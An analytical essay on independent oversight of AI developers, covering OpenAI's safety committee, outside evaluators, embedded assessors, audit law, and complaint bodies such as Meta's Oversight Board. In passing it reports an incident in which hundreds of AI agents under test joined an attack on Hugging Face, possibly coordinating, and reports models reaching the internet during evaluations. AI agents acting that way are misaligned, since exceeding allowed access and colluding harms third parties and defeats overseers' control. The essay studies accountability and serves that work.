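The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told the Associated Press in November 2025 that it could ask for a release to be delayed until certain protections were in place. He declined to say whether it had ever halted a release or required changes to one, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings. Even a known record of no halted releases would not show outsiders whether the committee was doing its job well. Staff who expect a refusal may fix problems first, or the committee may be approving everything.

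The Hugging Face incident exposed another limit of the power to halt releases. The agents were in a test, and that power does not obviously cover tests of a model the company has not yet released. The committee could perhaps have ordered better containment under its broader power to require protections, but to do so in time, it would have needed to hear about the 27 June alert before testing resumed on 7 July.

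### The promises to two attorneys general

In the United States, state attorneys general are generally responsible for making sure that charities use their assets for their stated purposes. This put the attorneys general of California and Delaware in a strong bargaining position when OpenAI wanted to restructure. OpenAI had planned to end the charity's control of the business, but dropped the plan in May 2025 after talks with both offices and with civic leaders.

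According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025), the two officials also met OpenAI in September 2025 over reports of how its products treated children, including a report that a young Californian had died by suicide after using a chatbot.

In October, Rob Bonta of California signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI, and Kathy Jennings of Delaware issued a statement that she did not object to the restructuring. Jennings published the main commitments:

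- The Foundation keeps the power to appoint and remove the company's directors.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and must disregard stockholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee stays within the Foundation and keeps its power to halt a release.
- Its chair sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's, may attend all the company's board meetings, and receives the information its directors get.
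- Within a year, the Foundation must have at least two directors, including that chair, who are not on the company's board.
- OpenAI gives the attorney general advance notice of significant changes to its corporate governance.

The commitment on safety decisions is considerably stricter than Delaware's ordinary rule. Directors of a normal public benefit corporation could weigh a small risk of disaster against a large profit, but OpenAI's directors have agreed not to consider profit in these decisions. Proving that they had secretly considered it would be difficult, because a director can nearly always give a mission-related reason for releasing a useful product.

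If OpenAI wanted to move the safety committee into the company, where its members would answer to the company's board, it would have to notify Jennings's office first. The notice would give the office time to ask questions, object publicly or go to court before the change took effect, though it would not give the office a veto. If Anthropic's founders and employees decided to weaken the trust, no attorney general would have comparable promises to rely on, because a charity has never controlled Anthropic.

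OpenAI had previously described some of these arrangements as its own policy, which it could change freely. After October 2025, a public official could ask a court to hold the company to a specific promise. Gaikwad and colleagues recommend looking for this kind of enforcement handoff.

The public cannot take that step itself. In California, a private person can ask the attorney general for permission to sue over a charity in the state's name, but the attorney general may refuse. Anyone can send either attorney general evidence that OpenAI has broken a promise, but neither has to act on it. California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, so an attorney general who has settled with a company won't necessarily be reluctant to take it to court. But both attorneys general are elected, and a successor might care less about the agreements.

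### How independent the overseers are

Independence has to survive three practical tests: who picks the overseers, who tells them what is happening, and who can get rid of them.

Anthropic's trustees pick their own successors and serve one-year terms. Anthropic (2026) describes them as independent of its management and investors, with no equity in the company. This is more financial independence than most boards can offer. Because the other trustees control reappointment, the short term does not make a trustee vulnerable to management.

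In October the trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chair; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist. One seat was empty. Mowshowitz thinks they look like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. They may not need AI expertise to choose sound directors, but without it they would find it harder to dispute management's reading of a technical evaluation.

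The board below them is less separate from management, although the trust was supposed to make it more independent. Because the trust controls most board seats, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from the usual requirement for an independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario's sister, on that committee, giving an executive a larger part in choosing directors.

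The overlap is more obvious at OpenAI, where every member of the Foundation's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board when the restructuring took effect. Because these directors were supervising themselves, the requirement for two separate directors matters, though two is still a small number. Sam Altman, the chief executive, sat on the safety committee when OpenAI created it in May 2024, but left that September when the company made it independent of management.

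OpenAI and Anthropic largely control what their overseers know. Kolter's right to attend board meetings helps only if staff bring problems to the board. A committee that relies on staff to report problems will tend to miss those that staff have underestimated, as OpenAI's did in June. Anthropic's trustees usually hear about a Risk Report only after management has approved it.

In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's charity dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. The directors had the formal authority to dismiss him, but employees and investors decided the outcome.

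Anthropic's structure already gives employees some of that influence. If Mowshowitz is right, they could join the founders and outvote the trust, so they would not have to threaten to resign.

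## Outside evaluators and auditors

OpenAI's safety committee and Anthropic's trustees depend heavily on what management tells them. Outside evaluators can look at some of the evidence themselves. They are organisations independent of the developer that test its models or review its safety work. The best known include the research groups METR, Redwood Research and Apollo Research, and two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

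Outside evaluators and auditors work with developers mostly by agreement. The agreement settles which models an evaluator sees, which staff it may question and how much it may publish. The developer then decides what to do about the findings.

### What evaluators get to see

An evaluator with the lowest level of access sends a model requests and reads the answers, as a customer would. This can reveal a dangerous ability, but the evaluator may not know whether a refusal came from the model or from a separate filter. Deeper access can include unfinished versions of the model, versions without filters, records of the model's reasoning, internal documents and conversations with staff.

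OpenAI has given some evaluators much more access than customers get. It stated in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that outside testers had received early versions of its o3 model as well as the final candidates for launch. Access to the final candidates matters because an evaluator who sees only an early version cannot vouch for the one the public will use.

When the UK institute tested the hacking ability of OpenAI's models, the models ran without the filters that normally block cyberattacks, and the institute deliberately gave them internet access. OpenAI later listed these tests among several incidents in which its models accessed the public internet during outside evaluations. Giving evaluators such deep access therefore creates its own risks, and someone harmed during such a test might have to seek answers from both the evaluator and the developer.

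These institutes have government backing but are not regulators. The UK set up its institute as a research body, and CAISI belongs to a standards agency. They can still influence a developer. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* credits the company's partnerships with the two institutes with "concrete improvements" to its systems. To judge how much influence the institutes have, outsiders would also need to know which recommendations OpenAI rejected.

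Evaluators usually accept confidentiality terms in return for access. According to Longterm Wiki's *Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5*, METR disclosed in its 2025 report on GPT-5 that it had worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that the report had to go through legal review. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI published seven principles for outside assessors, one of which gives the company time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. This delay makes sense for a security hole that attackers could exploit, but it is harder to justify when the finding is that managers ignored a warning, because it then mainly helps the company prepare its response.

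### Six days at OpenAI

On 29 July 2026 OpenAI reached an agreement with METR and Redwood Research for a review of the Hugging Face incident, and three researchers then spent six days at its offices over three visits. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) are unusually open about the review's terms, including what they could examine, what OpenAI could remove and where their evidence was limited. Platformer pointed out that OpenAI had no legal duty to make this much detail public.

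The agreement listed seven questions. They covered which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what the agents did and why, whether they hid their actions or worked together, and whether the design of the test contributed. OpenAI asked for the question about the test and set the review period, 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the records the researchers read dated from 7 July or later.

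Hugging Face would probably have chosen different questions for the investigation. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), the agreement excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach had spread, and whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were adequate. The researchers could explain why hundreds of agents joined the attack, but it was not their job to judge whether OpenAI should have resumed testing on 7 July. They also did not check whether the agents had used the same message board to attack anyone else.

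The day before the agreement, METR proposed that such investigations also ask whether an incident belonged to a wider pattern and how the behaviour had arisen in training. The review of OpenAI addressed neither question. METR also argued that independent researchers should ideally investigate the most serious incidents, or at least review the company's investigation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

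The researchers' access was good within its limits. OpenAI first gave them about 285 agent transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they noted in a draft that the data was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. To test the new set, the researchers took 100 random messages and tried to trace each one to the transcript of the agent that wrote it. They concluded that they had the vast majority of the relevant activity. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

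But they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the main model behind the attack, which OpenAI said it had also blocked its own researchers from using. METR took no fee but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models to analyse the data. One of those models had played a small part in the attack.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the scope and terms. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, although the private version had more than a hundred. The researchers could state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important to their conclusions, and they wrote that it had not, except where noted. They also changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. OpenAI did not show them its own report before publishing it, so they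 could not vouch for its contents.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* argued that the report was not independent in any sense, because OpenAI could redact it, withdraw the arrangement or decline to invite anyone next time. Wijk and his colleagues partly conceded the point in a footnote. They knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from calling in outsiders after future incidents. This affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stood by their main conclusions.

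The commenter goes too far, because the report contains much that embarrassed OpenAI, and the researchers got better data by criticising the data they had. But readers cannot tell which passages would have been blunter if METR had not needed to be invited back.

### The three dismissals

Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI during the review. About five weeks after the report came out, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed him and two colleagues on its safety staff: Mikita Balesni, who had also worked on the investigation, and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager.

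OpenAI said that the three had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. It described a pattern of misconduct that clearly broke its policies, but did not connect the dismissals with METR or the Hugging Face incident (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). On 9 October the company added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It did not publish details of any violation.

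The former employees each gave a different explanation. Korbak said OpenAI had told him orally, but not in writing, that the reason was the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a joint letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, added that OpenAI was still working out its policies during the investigation and that Korbak had tried to follow them as they stood.

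Balesni had been working with people outside OpenAI on commitments to ensure advanced models can be monitored. According to the letter, he consulted his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believed OpenAI had dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Wang's case involved an executive's email account. She said OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and its IT staff had failed to revoke it when she asked. When she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes. All three denied leaking a story about OpenAI's Astra model to The Information, a technology news site.

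Of the three people OpenAI dismissed, only Korbak has said that the company named METR as the reason, and Wang's account does not involve evaluators. It is therefore too simple to say that OpenAI dismissed all three for giving secrets to evaluators. OpenAI and Korbak could also both be partly right, if he broke a rule while doing what he and METR regarded as normal. A company has good reasons not to publish personnel files, but outsiders cannot settle the question without knowing the rule or the alleged breach.

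Even if OpenAI had good grounds for dismissing METR's main contact, the episode shows a weakness in access that depends on the developer's consent. METR needed staff to explain how OpenAI had assembled the data. Employees who do not know which answer might get them fired will tend to say less, and an evaluator may never learn what they left out. METR had no recognised way to challenge the dismissal. Whistleblower laws may not help much either, since they mainly protect people who report to the authorities or within the company.

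The three sent their letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, its Safety Advisory Group and another internal council. They asked the company to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. They feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR or to give outside auditors much less access.

### Embedded assessors

OpenAI has continued to work with METR. On 16 November it announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to place assessors inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols, including ones for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. The assessors can access unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, as each assessment requires. METR can set its own priorities in examining OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (a stage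 of training in which a model learns from rewards).

In September Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", but this programme offers less. Apollo may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. Its assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and argued that conversations with employees help evaluators find their blind spots (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

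Apollo's publication terms are better in one way than those of the July review. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo as saying that OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It cannot publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so.

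If an engineer tells Apollo that a manager dismissed an alert, these terms might allow Apollo to report only that OpenAI declined to confirm something relevant. That report would still be useful to readers, and the restriction gives the engineer some protection from being the sole source of a damaging claim. But it also leaves OpenAI with a good deal of control over evidence about its own conduct.

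The new rules give employees some of the clarity the three had asked for, but also narrow access in some of the ways they had feared. The timing does not prove that the dismissals caused the restrictions. Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's voluntary programme but thinks it falls short of Altman's promise.

The four assessors also have different jobs. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will mainly report to OpenAI's own researchers so that they can make improvements, a role closer to consultancy than to an audit for the public. Mowshowitz compares it to contract work and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

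### What the law adds to a financial audit

Companies pay for their financial audits too, so an evaluator paid by the company it evaluates can still be useful. The difference is that the law sets much of what a financial auditor may demand and must report. Under the UK's Companies Act 2006, an auditor can see the company's accounting records at any time and require its officers and employees to provide information. Anyone who knowingly or recklessly gives the auditor a materially misleading answer commits an offence. An auditor who cannot get the necessary information must say so in the report.

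| | METR and Redwood review | Apollo's embedded assessment | Company audit in the UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to staff | Nine researchers, interviewed by arrangement | Pre-approved staff; others once OpenAI is involved | Any officer or employee with relevant information |
| Company's control over the report | Could remove any non-public information beyond the scope and terms | May request removal of confidential information, but not just because it is unfavourable | No right to edit the auditor's opinion |
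| If the company withholds information | Reviewers could ask for more and describe the gaps | Apollo can report a refusal to confirm what staff said | The auditor must report the gap, and withholding can be an offence |

The law also makes it harder to remove an auditor. British shareholders can do so, but the auditor can first put its case to them in writing. In the United States, an auditor that finds a serious illegal act and cannot get the board to deal with it may have to inform the Securities and Exchange Commission. METR had no comparable duty to report OpenAI.

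These powers do not guarantee a good audit. Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts while earning large consulting fees from the company, which collapsed in 2001. In response, Congress restricted the other services auditors can sell to their clients and created a body to inspect audit firms. An AI developer creates a similar temptation when it gives an evaluator money, free computing or the prospect of more work, and no equivalent body inspects AI evaluators.

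Financial audit also gives outsiders limited protection. In *Caparo v Dickman* (1990), the House of Lords held that a company's auditors owed no duty of care to an investor who had relied on the accounts to buy its shares. The auditors worked for the shareholders as a body, to help them supervise the company. A law modelled on financial audit could force OpenAI to answer METR's questions but still leave Hugging Face without a claim against either organisation.

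Auditors also have detailed accounting standards to apply. AI evaluators have much less guidance, and even with a legal right to see every document, they would still need a standard for how much risk is acceptable. The audits the six companies promised at the White House have the same problem, because each company sets its own minimum standards.

### Licensed private overseers

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), policy researcher Dean Ball proposes that private oversight bodies, rather than a government agency, write standards for AI developers. A legislature would create a commission to license these bodies. Each body would publish technical standards for safety and security, certify developers that met them and audit those developers once a year. Developers could choose whether to join and which body to use.

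A certified developer would be protected from tort claims, meaning lawsuits over wrongful injury or damage, when the harm came from someone else's misuse of its model. The protection would not apply if the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The private body could also withdraw the protection from a developer that broke the standards, which would give it leverage that METR lacks.

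Under this plan, Hugging Face would keep its right to sue. The plan preserves claims over a developer's own use of a model, and Ball gives an example very close to the July incident: a model escapes from a test and starts defrauding people on the internet. Ball thinks the developer could and probably should be liable. The protection also doesn't affect consumer protection and other statutory claims.

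Under Ball's plan, people injured by a customer's misuse of a certified model could no longer hold the developer liable for ordinary carelessness alone. Suppose a criminal uses such a model to write ransomware that shuts down a clinic. The clinic could sue the criminal, if anyone could find them and they had any money. Today it could also sue the developer for carelessly failing to block such an obvious use, though that case would be difficult and might well fail.

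The plan also doesn't create a fund to pay the clinic. Ball estimates that only about half the money awarded in tort cases reaches the victims, compared with 85% under the American compensation scheme for vaccine injuries. This is a good argument for replacing some lawsuits with a better way of paying people. But the vaccine scheme gives injured people somewhere else to claim, while Ball's plan relies on the oversight bodies to prevent injuries. The clinic would also have no right to make a body investigate or withdraw the developer's certificate.

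Harm by agents could be hard to classify. If a business tells a certified model to compare suppliers' prices and the agent breaks into a supplier's server, the developer was not the one using the model, but the customer did not clearly misuse it either. The supplier could argue that the protection does not apply. The developer could reply that the customer gave the agent careless instructions or too much access.

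Ball argues that ordinary tort law is a poor way to govern a technology with so many uses, because juries without technical expertise would set the first standards and one bad ruling could set back the whole American industry. Telephone companies are not liable for every fraud committed by phone, and Ball thinks AI developers need similar protection. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a developer trains its model to refuse some requests and can monitor how people use it, while a telephone company has much less influence over what its callers say.

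The legal scholar Gabriel Weil takes nearly the opposite view in a 2024 paper that Ball cites. He wants tort law to make developers pay for more of the risk they create, including through punitive damages when a near miss shows that a far larger disaster was possible. This would give companies a financial reason to be careful even where no regulator had written a rule, but it would also increase the uncertainty that worries Ball.

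Competition between overseers is also open to the objection Charlie Bullock made to Anthropic's draft bill, that developers may choose whichever evaluator bothers them least. Ball answers that the commission could revoke a negligent body's licence. Every developer certified by that body would then lose its protection, which would give developers a reason to avoid lax overseers. Ball concedes that this penalty is a blunt instrument, and a commission might hesitate to use it because it would also hit companies that had done nothing wrong. Ball does not explain whether people injured before the revocation could then sue.

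Ball suggests changes that would leave injured people better off. The protection could stop above a certain level of damage, such as $500 million, or a certain number of deaths. Alternatively, courts could presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care but allow the injured person to prove otherwise. Under that presumption, the clinic could still sue, and the developer would still gain something from certification. Ball expects that some companies would then decline to join the voluntary scheme.

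## Independent complaint bodies: Meta's Oversight Board and the World Bank's Inspection Panel

An evaluator such as METR works on questions it has agreed on with the developer, and people the developer has harmed cannot add to them. Two bodies outside the AI industry act on complaints instead. Meta's Oversight Board hears appeals against Meta's decisions to remove or leave up posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. The World Bank's Inspection Panel hears complaints from people who say a project financed by the bank has harmed them.

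The board can overrule Meta, but mainly on single posts and at the request of people who use its platforms. People who have never dealt with the bank can complain to the panel, though it cannot order the bank to do anything.

### Appealing to the Oversight Board

The board began work in 2020, after scandals over users' data and Facebook's part in violence against the Rohingya in Myanmar had badly damaged the company's reputation. Its roughly 20 members include academics, journalists and human rights advocates. Facebook's *Establishing Structure and Governance for an Independent Oversight Board* (2019) explained that the company would pick a small first group to help choose the others, and that the board would then lead the selection of new members.

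People can appeal to the Oversight Board if Meta removed their post or left up a post they reported. They must first complete Meta's own appeal procedure and get a reference number from Meta, so in practice the route is for account holders. A committee of board members picks the cases, looking for ones that affect many people or raise a hard policy question. Meta can also refer cases.

The Oversight Board judges Meta's decision on a post against the company's own rules and against international human rights law. It can therefore find that Meta applied a rule correctly but that the rule itself is bad. According to Meta's *Further asked questions*, the company must obey the board's decision on the post and will apply it to identical posts in a similar context where feasible. Meta does not have to follow the board's policy recommendations, but it promises to answer each one publicly within 30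 days.

In 2023, the Oversight Board told Meta to take down a video in which Hun Sen, then prime minister of Cambodia, threatened political opponents. Kenji Yoshino, a constitutional lawyer and board member, recalls that members feared Cambodia would respond by banning Facebook or shutting down the internet. Meta removed the video anyway, but declined to follow the board's recommendation to suspend Hun Sen's accounts for at least six months.

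The board has published more than 200 decisions out of millions of requests, according to Engadget's *Meta isn’t setting its Oversight Board free just yet*. In 2021, its first full year, it overturned Meta in 14 of 20 cases. That rate is a poor measure of how often Meta gets things wrong, because the board chooses difficult cases and Meta sometimes admits an error as soon as the board asks about a post.

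The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) counts 317 recommendations since 2021 and lists 74% of them as ones that Meta has implemented, is still implementing or describes as work it already does. Only the first category clearly consists of completed changes, and Meta might have made some of those without the board. Meta had responded to 326 recommendations by December 2025, according to Turner's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (2026).

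In the podcast *Is Meta's Oversight Board a Model for AI Governance?* (Frazier, Klonick and Yoshino, 2026), Yoshino says he thinks the board's recommendations have achieved more than its binding decisions. Many of the posts the board orders Meta to remove were obviously left up by mistake, and a recommendation can address why nobody caught them. He gives the example of labels on manipulated media, which Meta introduced after the board ruled on an altered video of President Biden.

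### A deepfake of a Scottish councillor

In November 2025 a Facebook user posted a realistic video that appeared to show a Labour councillor in Scotland saying that refugees were welcome even if they committed rape. The video was almost certainly AI-generated, since the sound did not quite match the movements of the face. The video and the photo album it belonged to received more than 5,000 views in total.

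The councillor and one other person reported the video as bullying and harassment. Meta's systems did not prioritize the reports, and no human reviewed them. Both people appealed to Meta, but no human reviewed the appeals either. The other person then appealed to the board. Meta examined the video only when the board raised the case, and it concluded that the post broke no rules and did not need an AI label.

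In *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views*, decided on 17 September 2026, the Oversight Board overruled Meta and ordered it to remove the video, ten months after it appeared. A majority held that the video was hate speech because it accused refugees as a group of serious sexual crimes. A minority thought it was aimed at the politician's supposed opinions and deserved more protection as political speech.

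The board found that the video did not break Meta's bullying rules, which give public figures less protection than private individuals, so the councillor's own complaint failed. The councillor still got the video taken down, but because of what it said about other people. The board cannot award compensation, and people who have already watched a video do not learn from its removal that it was fake.

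Most of the board's proposals that might help future victims are only recommendations, which Meta can reject as long as it does so publicly. The board recommended wider use of "high risk" labels, heavier penalties for accounts that repeatedly share deceptive AI content, and more data on when Meta applies its labels. Bell (2026), in *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are 'consistently and fundamentally inadequate'*, explains that the board also wants Meta to prioritize AI content that people report.

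### Who pays for the board

Meta pays for the board through a trust. The Oversight Board's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the trust as irrevocable and says that Meta cannot remove members. Meta has put in more than $280 million, including $150 million in July 2022. That is about $1.4 million for each of the roughly 200 published decisions, although the money also paid for policy work.

The Oversight Board's irrevocable trust prevents Meta from taking back its money but doesn't require it to contribute more. In April 2026 Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta had cut the board's funding significantly, signalled further cuts for 2027 and 2028, and told members it might then stop funding the board altogether. Staff were expecting another round of layoffs. In May Meta agreed to contribute more. Social Media Today, citing Reuters, reported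 that the new contribution was $13 million and would fund the board through at least 2028.

Meta also controls what the board may work on. Engadget reported in April that some AI companies had privately signalled they were open to working with the board, but Meta would have to approve changes to the board's legal documents and had not done so. Meta's hesitation is understandable, because it competes with those companies and board members have heard confidential briefings about its systems. But the need for its approval lets Meta prevent the board from hearing complaints about its rivals.

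Meta can also leave the board out of the decisions that matter most. In January 2025 it ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hate speech without consulting the board. Engadget's *Civil society groups urge Meta’s Oversight Board to resign in protest* reported that a coalition of more than 250 campaigners, fact-checkers and other advocates called on the members to resign. The board carried on, and its ruling on the Scottish video shows that it will still decide against Meta. But someone who wanted to challenge the policy change itself would have had no post to appeal about.

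### The World Bank's Inspection Panel

The World Bank lends mainly to governments, so villagers who lose their land to a dam it finances are not its customers. The bank's executive directors, who represent the member countries, created the Inspection Panel in 1993, after an independent review found serious failings in the bank's handling of the Sardar Sarovar dam in India.

Any two or more people in a project's area can ask the panel to investigate, either directly or through a representative. They must show that the project has harmed them or is likely to, that the harm is linked to the bank's failure to follow its own policies, and that they have already raised the matter with the bank's staff. The panel can keep their names confidential, which matters because they are in effect complaining about their own government's project.

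The World Bank's managers have 21 working days to respond to a complaint. The panel then decides whether to recommend an investigation, which the bank's directors must authorise. In the panel's early years the directors, some of whom represented the governments that had borrowed the money, sometimes refused or narrowed the investigations it proposed. In 1999 they agreed to stop debating the merits of a complaint when deciding whether to authorise an investigation. Since 2020 the people complaining and the borrowing government have also been able to try mediation before an investigation starts.

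The panel can find that the bank broke its own rules and that people suffered as a result. It cannot rule against the borrowing government or its contractors, because it has authority only over the bank's conduct. It also cannot stop a loan or award compensation. Managers have six weeks to propose a plan in response to its report, and the directors decide what the bank will do. Complainants cannot appeal that decision.

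Some complaints have had large effects. In 2015 people living along a road project in western Uganda told the panel that construction workers had sexually abused local girls. The bank cancelled its funding for the project that December, and the panel's report the following year found serious failures of supervision. The bank then supported programmes for survivors and set up a task force on gender-based violence in its projects.

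A complaint can also end the bank's involvement without making people any safer. In 2000, after a highly critical report by the panel, China withdrew its request for a loan to resettle about 58,000 farmers in Qinghai, a province with a large Tibetan population, and said it would pay for the scheme itself. The complaint kept the bank's money out of the project, but people who still objected could no longer complain to the panel.

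Studies of such bodies have generally found that remedies fall short of what the findings call for. *Glass Half Full?* (2016), by a group of civil society organisations, reviewed the complaint mechanisms of eleven development finance institutions and concluded that the outcomes rarely made up adequately for the harm. *Remedy in Development Finance* (2022), by the UN human rights office, reached a similar conclusion and recommended that lenders set aside money in advance for remedies. Campaigners who help people bring complaints wrote much of the 2016 review, but the shortfall it describes is to be expected when the institution under criticism decides how to respond.

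The bank's private-sector lending arm has a separate complaints body, which in 2013 criticised the lender's supervision of a coal power plant in the Indian state of Gujarat. Managers disputed much of the criticism, and local fishermen and farmers sued the lender in the United States. In 2019 they won an important Supreme Court ruling on the lender's immunity, but they later lost the case and got no remedy, despite the complaints body's favourable report.

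### Design choices for an AI complaints body

Under a rule like the panel's, Hugging Face could ask for an investigation without having an OpenAI account, a contract or any shares. It would need to show harm, which it easily could, and link the harm to a policy that OpenAI had failed to follow, which would be much harder. The World Bank's policies set out in some detail when staff should consult people who will lose their homes and how to compensate them. Developers' safety frameworks leave far more to the company's judgement, as Stelling and colleagues found, so a panel could investigate thoroughly and still have no clear rule to apply.

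The two bodies also differ in several other ways that anyone designing one for AI would have to settle.

| | Oversight Board | Inspection Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Control of the agenda | The board chooses its cases; Meta can add some | The panel recommends; the bank's directors authorise |
| Money | A trust to which only Meta contributes | The bank's budget, which the directors approve |
| Access to documents | Meta answers the board's questions, but can decline some | The panel can see the bank's records and question its staff |
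| Binding force | Decisions on posts bind Meta; policy advice does not | None |
| Published replies | Meta answers each recommendation | Managers answer each report |

Access to documents would probably matter most to a firm in Hugging Face's position. Anyone can watch the Scottish video and judge it, but only OpenAI had the full record of what its agents did in July. A complaints body that relied on the developer to answer its questions would have the same difficulty METR had at first, when OpenAI chose which transcripts METR saw. The Inspection Panel's right to examine the World Bank's own files is a much better model.

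Binding force would be harder to copy from either body. Meta can obey the board by deleting a video, which is a very small burden. An AI developer might well agree in advance to obey comparable orders, such as to restore an account, delete stolen files or preserve the logs of an incident. It would be most tempted to ignore orders to stop a test or withdraw a model, because those would be far more burdensome.

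### Proposals from the board's members

Several members of the Oversight Board have argued that AI developers need something similar. They have an interest in saying so, since the board would like more work and other sources of funding, but they also know the model's weaknesses better than most people. Two of them made the case in December 2025 in *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media’s Tribulations* (Carozza and Nossel, 2025). Suzanne Nossel later argued that Claude's constitution needed outside oversight of the kind the board gives Meta.

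*What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, July 2026) sets out the most specific plan. It proposes independent bodies that decide particular cases and publish their reasons. These bodies would have irrevocable funding, members from around the world with fixed terms, and a duty to act within a defined remit. The company would have to obey some decisions and reply publicly to all of them. The bodies would apply standards that the company cannot change for its own convenience, such as human rights law. That would partly solve the problem of vague frameworks, though human rights law offers little guidance on how to isolate a test server.

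In Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*, another founding member of the board suggests a somewhat different design, in which an industry-wide fund rather than one company pays for the body, and the body can look into emerging risks before anyone has been hurt. Its reports would also go to investors, who can put pressure on a company when the body's advice is not binding.

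Neither plan specifies who could bring a case. Both describe in detail who should sit on the body and how to protect its members from the company, but a body could meet every condition and still be closed to complaints from Hugging Face. The plans also don't specify which decisions a developer would have to obey. Abiri's proposal for a second look by an ombudsman, tribunal or regulator is clearer about who could complain, though it mainly concerns people affected by a model's decisions or answers.

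On 1 October 2026 the Oversight Board addressed AI developers in an open letter, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026). According to Sina Finance (2026), the board argued that any oversight body needs a diverse membership, should not work in isolation and must be independent of the companies it oversees. The board had already begun to examine other companies' products, and in July it reported that leading AI models might be restricting free expression (Bell, 2026). Developers other than Meta had no duty to reply to the board.

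Most of the other recent calls for independent oversight are about testing models or slowing their development. *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (Pielemeier, 2026) compares four open letters from 2026. Two concentrate on outside evaluators. A third, signed by 1,386 employees of AI companies, asks the US government to help gain time to deal with the risks. The fourth, signed mainly by academics and civil society groups from outside the West, takes a broader human rights approach and asks for accountability as well as oversight. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called in July for an American-led standards body, according to *How to Design a Better AI Regulator* (Klonick, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026). A complaints body could apply such standards, but someone would still have to hear the complaints.

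### Secrecy, scale and borrowed legitimacy

Yoshino tried to interest other technology companies in the Oversight Board and had "one door slammed in our face after another". The companies worried about confidential information reaching a body tied to Meta, and did not want a competitor to take the credit. They also had little reason to pay for the board when they could read its published decisions for free. Yoshino concludes that a board created by one developer will probably never serve the others. Yoshino would prefer several companies to fund a board from the start, but would still want more than one such body so that none has too much power.

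Secrecy is a more serious problem for AI than for social media, because some of the evidence could help people build weapons or break into computers. A developer could still show that evidence to a complaints body in confidence, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done with METR.

The objection about scale depends on which complaints the body would hear. Kate Klonick, a law professor who has followed Meta's Oversight Board since its creation, estimates that it takes perhaps one case in 100,000. An AI board that tried to review chatbots' answers would do no better. Klonick thinks critics make too much of this, because many complaints concern simple errors that the company is happy to correct, and a few well-chosen cases can change the policy behind thousands of others. That does little for a person whose appeal the board never picks. But an AI body could give priority to serious incidents, which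 are much rarer than disputes over content moderation. Appeals Centre Europe, which the Oversight Board's trust helped to fund, received more than 24,000 such disputes in a year.

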